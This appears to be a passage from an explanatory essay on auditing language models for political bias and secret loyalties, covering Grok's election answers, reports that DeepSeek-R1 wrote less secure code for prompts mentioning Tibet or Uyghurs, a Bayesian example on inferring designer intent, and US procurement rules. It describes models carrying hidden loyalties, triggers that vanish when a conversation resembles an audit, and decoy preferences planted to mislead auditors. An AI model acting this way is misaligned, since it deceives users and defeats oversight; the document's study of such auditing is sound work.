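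Convovo then repeated the question for 30 races without web search, as Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes. Grok declined to choose in 27 races and named the Democrat in the other three, while GPT still named the Democrat in 24. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is in its parameters and that Grok's picks depend mainly on its search terms and sources.

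That may understate the role of Grok's parameters, because they influence which search terms it writes and how it weighs the results. A better test would give both models the same fixed set of articles for each race. Convovo also found that a request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. These may be hidden instructions, so an outsider can't rule out the prompt as a cause either.

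Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, came closer to separating loyalty to Musk from ideology. The study compared 1,614 politicians' biographies on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Grokipedia's version seemed to have a more conservative author than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. If the model favoured people because of their ties to Musk, the biographies of Republicans in races where his political action committee spent money should have shown an extra shift, but they did not. This is evidence against spillover from Musk to the candidates he backs, though only in encyclopedia articles.

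### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the model R1 in January 2025 and made its parameters public. In November, the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned certain groups or places. These included Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans).

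CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, such as connecting to a database. The researchers combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, which might say that the model was writing code for a bank based in Taiwan. They sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model rated each answer's security. On a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

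The firm published only a few rates, so the table adds figures from an earlier Washington Post report on the research, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*.

| What the system prompt mentioned | Answers with serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 19% |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% |
| An industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% |
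| An industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% |

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong and 61% of those for the Islamic State. Western models refused to help the Islamic State as well, but almost always wrote code for Falun Gong.

When prompts involved industrial control systems, mentioning Tibet raised the rate of flaws from 22.8% to 27.2%, an increase of about a fifth. CrowdStrike describes an increase of almost 50% because it compares the 27.2% with the 19% for prompts that mentioned neither Tibet nor those systems. If each rate comes from 250 answers, as the design suggests, the typical chance error in the 4.4-point difference is about four points. Comparing the answers task by task might reduce the error, but the published figures don't allow this.

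Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike's report gives a rate for only one narrow scenario involving Tibet. With 121 versions of the prompt, a few would have high rates by chance. CrowdStrike says several prompts had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't publish the full results or say how it accounted for testing so many prompts. It also advertises its security products in the report, so it stands to gain if readers worry about insecure code.

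In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher writing as gersonkroiz describes trying to reproduce the finding with a colleague. They compared two of CrowdStrike's trigger phrases with a control on 20 tasks, running each task five times, and saw no noticeable difference. They still saw none after replacing the judge's five-point scale with yes-or-no questions. They also ran 282 examples from an existing security benchmark, which checks code with a program instead of a language model, and again found no noticeable difference.

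The failed replication is not strong evidence that CrowdStrike was wrong. In the main test, the judge rated about 85% of R1's answers vulnerable even without a trigger, so the rate had little room to rise. With 100 answers for each phrase, chance would typically shift the difference between two rates by about five points, which could hide an effect the size of the one for Tibet. The researchers also say that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

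Their results on refusals are harder to reconcile with CrowdStrike's. R1 completed ordinary programming tasks for an invented company that promoted Falun Gong, and refused only when the prompt called the group terrorist. Counting refusals requires no security expertise, so a difference in expertise probably doesn't explain the gap, but the two teams' different tasks and prompts might.

### Why the code might be worse

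Three of the possible causes involve training. DeepSeek could have trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. Training R1 to follow the Chinese government's political line could also have accidentally had this effect. Or the model might have picked up the difference in pretraining, either because the text was hostile to these groups or because code connected with places like Tibet was lower quality.

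CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association then affected its code, which would be a case of emergent misalignment. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so some political training is plausible. The US standards agency NIST (2025) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. This is evidence of a political slant, but it does not show what causes the insecure code.

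CrowdStrike's explanation is that DeepSeek's political training also affected its coding. This would not require an effect to spread from one group to another, since the training and the coding requests could concern the same groups. Testing for spread between groups would require knowing which ones were in the training data, which DeepSeek has not disclosed.

The result for the Islamic State suggests that Chinese political training may not be the whole explanation. Governments and news organisations around the world condemn that group, so a model could learn from ordinary text to associate it with harm. Western models might also write worse code for it when they don't refuse. CrowdStrike tested several Western models with the same prompts but published their rates only for prompts without triggers.

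The faulty code could be the result of sabotage or carelessness. In one answer for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote code that was not valid PHP, the programming language it was supposed to use. Code that fails to run would be a poor way to sabotage anyone. An app for Uyghurs did run, but it left the administrators' page open to everyone. That flaw would serve a saboteur better, but careless programming can also produce it.

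The prompt is easier to investigate here than in Grok's case because CrowdStrike ran the public model directly, without the filters or hidden instructions that DeepSeek's own app might add. The trigger phrases might still have distracted the model regardless of their political content. Researchers could check this with equally unusual but harmless phrases, such as a mention of a system run by a stamp-collecting society.

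| Possible cause | Observation that would help | Has anyone published it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate targeting | Training examples or instructions that ask for worse code | No |
| Side effect of political training | Copies trained with and without the political examples, where only the first writes worse code for these groups | No |
| Associations from pretraining | The same gap in the pretrained model | No |
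| Distraction by the prompt | The same gap with unusual but harmless phrases | No; CrowdStrike tested ordinary phrases but gives few of their rates |

DeepSeek could check the first two from its own records and models. It had not replied to the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Some readers inferred intent anyway. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use "any tool at its disposal" against the United States. Uren thinks this conclusion is not entirely justified on technical grounds.

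Outsiders could check the third, because DeepSeek released the pretrained model behind R1. They could also test a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. CrowdStrike reports that this smaller model often showed even stronger biases than R1. The original Llama is public, so researchers could give both versions the same prompts. If only the retrained version wrote worse code for Tibet, it would have acquired the tendency from R1's answers, though researchers would still not know how R1 acquired it.

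## From an auditor's finding to a designer's intent

Outsiders could describe how Grok and DeepSeek-R1 behaved, but not what xAI and DeepSeek had meant them to do. An auditor who finds that a model favours some entity has the same difficulty. Suppose the entity is B, the running-shoe company. There are three main explanations:

- *B targeted*: the designer trained the model to favour B.
- *A targeted*: the designer trained the model to favour A, and the effect spread to B.
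- *Neither targeted*: nobody trained the model to favour either company.

"Neither targeted" includes preferences left over from pretraining, preferences picked up while the model was learning something else, and preferences the model reaches by reasoning. xAI explained Grok's searches for Musk's opinions in this last way.

### Secret loyalties

If the designer targeted B and kept quiet about it, the model may have a *secret loyalty*. Kwon and colleagues (2026) define this term in two ways in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Under the fuller definition, a model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors, users or others it affects. That actor, called the *principal*, might be a country, a company or a single executive. The shorter definition,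 in the paper's abstract, leaves out intention. A model that became loyal to its maker's chief executive by accident, without anyone disclosing it, would fit only the shorter definition.

An auditor cannot establish a secret loyalty in the fuller sense from behaviour alone. Two designers could produce models with identical parameters, one on purpose and the other by accident, and no test of the models could show which was intended. Disclosure is easier to check than intent, because the auditor can read what the designer has published about the model.

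A model can also favour B without being loyal to it. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* calls subtly favouring an entity "quite different" from reasoning strategically to advance a principal's interests. A model that recommends B's shoes too often might do nothing to help B when a user asks for advice on suing it.

### A worked example

The finding can still make some explanations more likely than others. How much depends on how common each kind of training is and how often each would produce the finding. In an example with invented numbers, auditors test 10,000 models. The designer targeted B in 2% of them, A in 8%, and neither in 90%.

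| | B targeted | A targeted | Neither targeted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 200 | 800 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that auditors find favour for B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.02 | |
| Models with that finding | 140 | 240 | 180 | 560 |
| Share of those models | 25% | 43% | 32% | |
| Chance that the model also favours A more than B | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| Models with both findings | 7 | 192 | 18 | 217 |
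| Share of those models | 3% | 88% | 8% | |

This calculation applies Bayes' rule using counts. A model whose designer targeted B is 35 times as likely to produce the first finding as a model with no target. But models with no target are 45 times as common as models targeting B, so they still account for more of these findings.

After the second finding, that the model favours A even more than B, the probability that the designer targeted B is only 3%. But the probability that the designer targeted some entity rises to 92%, from 68% after the first finding and 10% before any testing. The second finding is therefore a reason to look more closely at A. The explanation may be harmless, since A might have openly commissioned the model as its own sales assistant.

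The results depend heavily on how often training on A spreads to B. The next table varies only that assumption. Each cell gives the chances that B, A or neither was the target, in that order. Because of rounding, the three don't always add up to exactly 100%.

| Chance that training on A produces favour for B | After the first finding | After both findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25%, 43%, 32% | 3%, 88%, 8% |
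| 0.1 | 35%, 20%, 45% | 8%, 72%, 20% |
| 0.05 | 39%, 11%, 50% | 12%, 56%, 32% |
| 0.02 | 42%, 5%, 54% | 19%, 34%, 48% |

In the last row, training on A makes favour for B no more common than among models with no target. In that case, "neither targeted" is the most likely explanation even with both findings. Nobody has measured the real rate for companies. Lamerton and Roger found regular spread to other politicians in only one version of their model, which suggests that the rate varies a lot between training runs.

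The probabilities for the second finding also assume that the auditor chose A before looking at the results. An auditor who compares B with dozens of companies will often find one that the model treats more favorably than B, whatever the cause. Suppose the search raises the chance of finding such a company from 0.05 to 0.2 when the designer targeted B, and from 0.1 to 0.5 when there was no target. The probabilities after both findings then become 9%, 62% and 29%, which is much less decisive.

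A designer who expects an audit could exploit this reasoning by training a stronger preference for A as a decoy. Without a decoy, A comes out ahead in 5% of cases where the designer targeted B. If 40% of designers who targeted B used a decoy, the probability that the designer targeted B, given both findings, would rise from 3% to 21%.

### What further evidence adds

*Matched control entities* mainly help rule out false findings. If B is a large, popular sportswear company, the controls should be too, because a model may favor popular companies in general. Suppose better controls reduce the rate of false findings among models with no target from 2% to 0.5%. After the first finding, the probability is then 33% that B was targeted, 56% that A was and 11% that neither was. The controls don't help distinguish the first two explanations. A is still 12/7 times as likely as B to have been the target,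 because the preference for B is equally real in both cases.

To tell whether the designer targeted A or B, the auditor needs to test more than those two companies. The model's preference will probably be strongest for the targeted company and weaker for companies that have less in common with it, but a comparison between A and B gives only two points on that pattern. An auditor who also tests several of B's rivals, suppliers and owners can see whether the preference weakens with distance from A, with distance from B or with neither.

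Comparison with the *base model* shows whether the latest fine-tuning introduced the preference. Suppose the base model favours B just as much, and that this result has a probability of 0.7 if nobody targeted either company but only 0.1 if somebody did. The probability that nobody targeted either company then rises to 77%, from 32% after the first finding alone. Finding that the preference is new is weaker evidence about intention, because the fine-tuning could have produced it through drift or as a side effect of training on another subject. The comparison also can't rule out deliberate targeting when the base model was trained, since someone could have tampered with the pretraining text.

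Saved copies of the model from several points in training are more useful to an auditor than a single "before" model. If the model starts to favour B between two of these copies, the auditor knows which training data to read and which weeks of the company's records to request.

Training data can be much stronger evidence of intent than any behavioural test. Three thousand conversations praising B are hard to explain unless somebody wanted praise for B. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. But data can get into a training set by mistake. For example, a researcher might build a model loyal to B for a safety experiment, and its conversations might leak into the training data for an ordinary product.

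Draganov and colleagues found that a preference can survive an attempt to filter it out of the data, so finding no praise for B there is weaker evidence of innocence. The data's effect can also differ from its purpose, as when business training contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7.

*Change logs* come closest to showing intention, because they can record who added the conversations, when, and who approved them. Instructions are better evidence of intention than timestamps. If an employee told another language model to write thousands of conversations in which the assistant quietly steers users toward B, that prompt is also better evidence than the conversations themselves. A log entry that reads "added 3,000 dialogues" doesn't explain why they were added, and the employee who ran the job may not have known what the data were for.

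A person who can tamper with training may also be able to tamper with the logs. An unexplained gap in the logs should make the auditor suspicious, but the auditor cannot tell from the gap alone whether B was the target. Keeping independent copies of the logs would help, as would requiring two people to approve every change to the training data.

### Why a peak is not proof

Suppose the auditor tests 20 shoe companies and the model favours B more than any other. In the worked example, 560 models favour B, and A does not come out ahead in 343 of them. Of those 343, the designer targeted B in 133 and A in 48, and nobody targeted either in 162. The probability that the designer targeted B rises from 25% to 39%, but it is still more likely, at 47%, that nobody targeted either company.

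One reason is that some company has to come first. If a model treated all 20 companies equally, and each measurement had a typical chance error of five points, the top company would still score about nine points above the average. The auditor can check for this by testing B again with new questions, because a lead that came from chance will mostly disappear.

A similar problem arises when an auditor searches a list of possible beneficiaries. The list of people and organisations with the motive and means to corrupt a major model is short enough to search systematically. But if a list contains 25 innocent entities, each with a 2% chance of a false finding, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is about 40%. The auditor should report how many entities were on the list, not just the one that stood out.

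A real peak can also fall on a company the designer didn't target. Training on A can change the model's answers about B more than its answers about A if B has the larger gradient, or if the answers about A were already almost all favourable. The designer may also have targeted a company that the auditor didn't test, in which case B is only the target's closest neighbour among the companies tested.

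Conversely, a deliberate preference may not produce a peak. A designer who wanted to help B could train the model to praise every shoe company a little and B slightly more, and the profile would then look like a general preference for shoe companies.

### How accidents can hide deliberate loyalties

AI safety researchers have compared secret loyalties with other hidden motives a model might have, such as a drive to preserve itself. They distinguish a motive's origin from its content. An employee could create a loyalty on purpose by slipping data into training to make the model loyal to them, while a badly designed reward could produce loyalty to the chief executive by accident. Other motives can also have either origin. An extremist might plant an ideology in the training data, while a drive for self-preservation might emerge without anyone intending it.

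Deliberate tampering gives defenders some advantages. The culprit has to reach the data or the parameters through systems that the company controls, and doing so may leave traces. The culprit also has a career and perhaps freedom to lose, so the threat of punishment can deter tampering, though it can't deter an accident. But an intelligent culprit can find out how the audits work and keep adjusting the training until the model passes them.

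Punishment deters people from planting loyalties in a model only if investigators can trace a loyalty to whoever planted it. Accidental loyalties make this harder, and there are several reasons to expect them. A model that knows who made it needs only a simple rule to become loyal to its maker. Its training may reward answers that happen to suit the company's leaders. The text it learned from is full of people and fictional characters who are loyal to their creators. If auditors often found accidental loyalties, each new loyalty would be weaker evidence that someone had planted it, and a designer who had done so could claim it was accidental.

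A model's loyalty is therefore weaker evidence that someone trained it in deliberately the more prominent its beneficiary is in the training data. A model could easily pick up a liking for a famous founder from the millions of documents that mention them. Hardly any documents mention a middle manager with access to the training system, so if a model goes out of its way to help that manager, the loyalty is harder to explain as an accident.

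The worked example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose B is so famous that 20% of models with no target favour it, instead of 2%. The chance that the designer targeted B, given only the first finding, falls from 25% to 6%. If B is so obscure that only 0.2% of such models favour it, the chance rises to 35%. (Training on A would probably also spread less often to an obscure company, which would raise it further.)

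But this argument changes only one assumption. Prominent people and companies are often rich and powerful too, and may have more opportunity to corrupt a model. If a famous B has a 10% prior chance of being the target instead of 2%, and the chance of no target falls correspondingly to 82%, the result is 27%. This is slightly above the original 25%, so B's fame has not made the finding less incriminating. Musk is both one of the most written-about people in the world and the owner of the company that trained Grok. We can't tell from his fame alone which of these facts matters more.

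The conditions under which a loyalty appears can be better evidence of intent than who benefits from it. A preference for B that shows up in any conversation about shoes could easily be an accident. A preference that appeared only after a particular password, or vanished whenever the conversation resembled an audit, would be harder to explain that way. If someone claimed that the data had leaked from a safety experiment, the company could check whether the experiment had taken place.

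The more common accidental favouritism is, the more easily a designer can pass off deliberate favouritism as an accident, but nobody has good figures on how common it is. Finke and Casper's results suggest that mild favouritism toward a model's own maker is not unusual, but they don't show how much of it was intentional.

### Blaming the innocent and excusing the guilty

An auditor who treated favour for B as proof of intent would accuse the designers of all 560 models in the worked example, and would be wrong about 420 of them. Designers had trained 240 of those 420 models to favour a different company, which might deserve criticism, but not for intending to favour B.

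A more careful auditor might accuse a designer only if the model didn't favour A more than B. This rule would miss 7 of the 140 designers who had targeted B, and 210 of the 343 accusations would still be wrong. Requiring a written instruction to favour B would protect almost all the innocent designers, but also every guilty one who had been careful not to write one.

A designer who wants to favour B could also use spillover as an excuse. They could train the model to praise A, test it, see that B benefits as well, and release it, then truthfully say that the training data concerned only A. They would still have intended to favour B in the usual sense of the word, because they wanted that result and planned for it. But if they cared only about A and merely noticed the effect on B, people could reasonably disagree about whether they intended it.

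One reply is that designers can be responsible for effects they did not intend. A user who gets worse advice because a model favours B is no better off if the cause was an accident. The designer chose the training, profits from the model and can usually change it, so it is reasonable to expect them to look for such effects and remove them. On this view, an auditor can ask for a repair without first establishing whether the effect was intended.

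However, designers can't reasonably be expected to predict every side effect, given how often the researchers in Ye and colleagues' experiment failed to do so. Designers could more easily meet a duty to test the finished model and fix the problems they find.

Intention should still affect the penalty. If a company faced the same consequences for sabotage as for an honest mistake, the rule would do nothing extra to discourage sabotage. A dishonest designer may also repair one preference and plant another, so evidence of intention is a reason to examine that designer's other models, while an honest mistake may not be.

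### The US order on "woke AI"

A US rule on government purchases of language models depends on the developer's intent. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or the user can readily see them.

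Like the fuller definition of a secret loyalty, the rule depends on what the designer intended and whether other people can see what the designer did. The rule doesn't cover a preference between shoe companies, so suppose instead that A and B are politicians from the same party. A designer who secretly trained a model to favour either one would break the rule. If the designer targeted A and the model also came to favour B, the favour for B would add to the violation only if the designer had intended it. If nobody had targeted either politician, the model could still favour B strongly without anyone having intentionally encoded a judgment.

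The neutrality principle also requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". This wording does not explicitly require intent, although "manipulate" could imply it. An agency might therefore object to an accidental slant under this part of the principle even if it could not under the other part.

One of the order's examples leaves the designer's intention unclear. An image model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, and the order attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. The developer may have wanted to change how the model depicted Vikings, or may have wanted more varied pictures of, say, doctors and teachers, with the change to Vikings as a side effect. The second possibility would be much like training on A whose effects spread to B.

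The order does not explain how an agency should establish intention. It directs the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to let vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing ideological judgments, for example by sharing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding the model's parameters. If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the breach within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service.

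### From intention to results

Later guidance repeats the order's wording but calls for evidence mostly about what models do. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model and its training. An agency that needs more can ask about system prompts, content filters and training done abroad. It can also ask about changes made to comply with another government's regulations, which would be relevant to a model like DeepSeek's.

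OMB also suggests that agencies ask for the results of bias tests that use pairs of prompts. A tester might ask the same question about two politicians and compare the answers, much as an auditor compares B with a control. If a vendor resells another company's model, the agency can ask what changes the vendor made, including any fine-tuning.

These requests would help an agency find a preference and sometimes establish when it arose. They do not specifically cover the training examples, the instructions for writing them or the change logs, the records most likely to reveal intent. The vendor also carries out many of the tests. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

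The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) moves further toward judging results rather than intent. Its contract clause defines a neutral model as one that "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The word "intentionally" remains only in the part of the clause about partisan framing in answers to general questions. Elsewhere, the contractor must test for systematic bias and correct any that the government finds material, at no extra cost, even if nobody shows that the contractor intended it. If the contractor does not fix it in time, the department can withhold payment, stop using part of the system or pursue termination.

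The clause also requires advance written notice of changes likely to affect neutrality. This gives the department a chance to test a model before and after a change, as an auditor would with the base model. If the model were found to favour B, the department could ask for a repair in all three cases of the worked example, provided the preference was political, systematic and material.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, included the ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments in an early draft of its contract clause, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. GSA dropped the ban from the version it issued in the autumn, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). That version instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model that answers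 factual questions accurately and objectively.

Reasonable effort is a test of the contractor's conduct and doesn't require proof of motive. A designer who trained a model to praise A might fail the test if they never checked its effect on related entities, but might pass if they checked carefully and missed the effect. The government can run its own tests for bias and suspend use of the model at any time. If a change to the model materially increases bias, the contractor has seven days to report it. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

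The order itself remains in force, and the Pentagon issued guidance on applying it the day after the GSA clause took effect. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory but each part of the department can adapt the contract language to the purchase and its risks. The guidance also acknowledges that contractors closer to the original developer can generally supply more information. A reseller could honestly report that a model favours B but have no records showing whether the developer had targeted B, A or neither.
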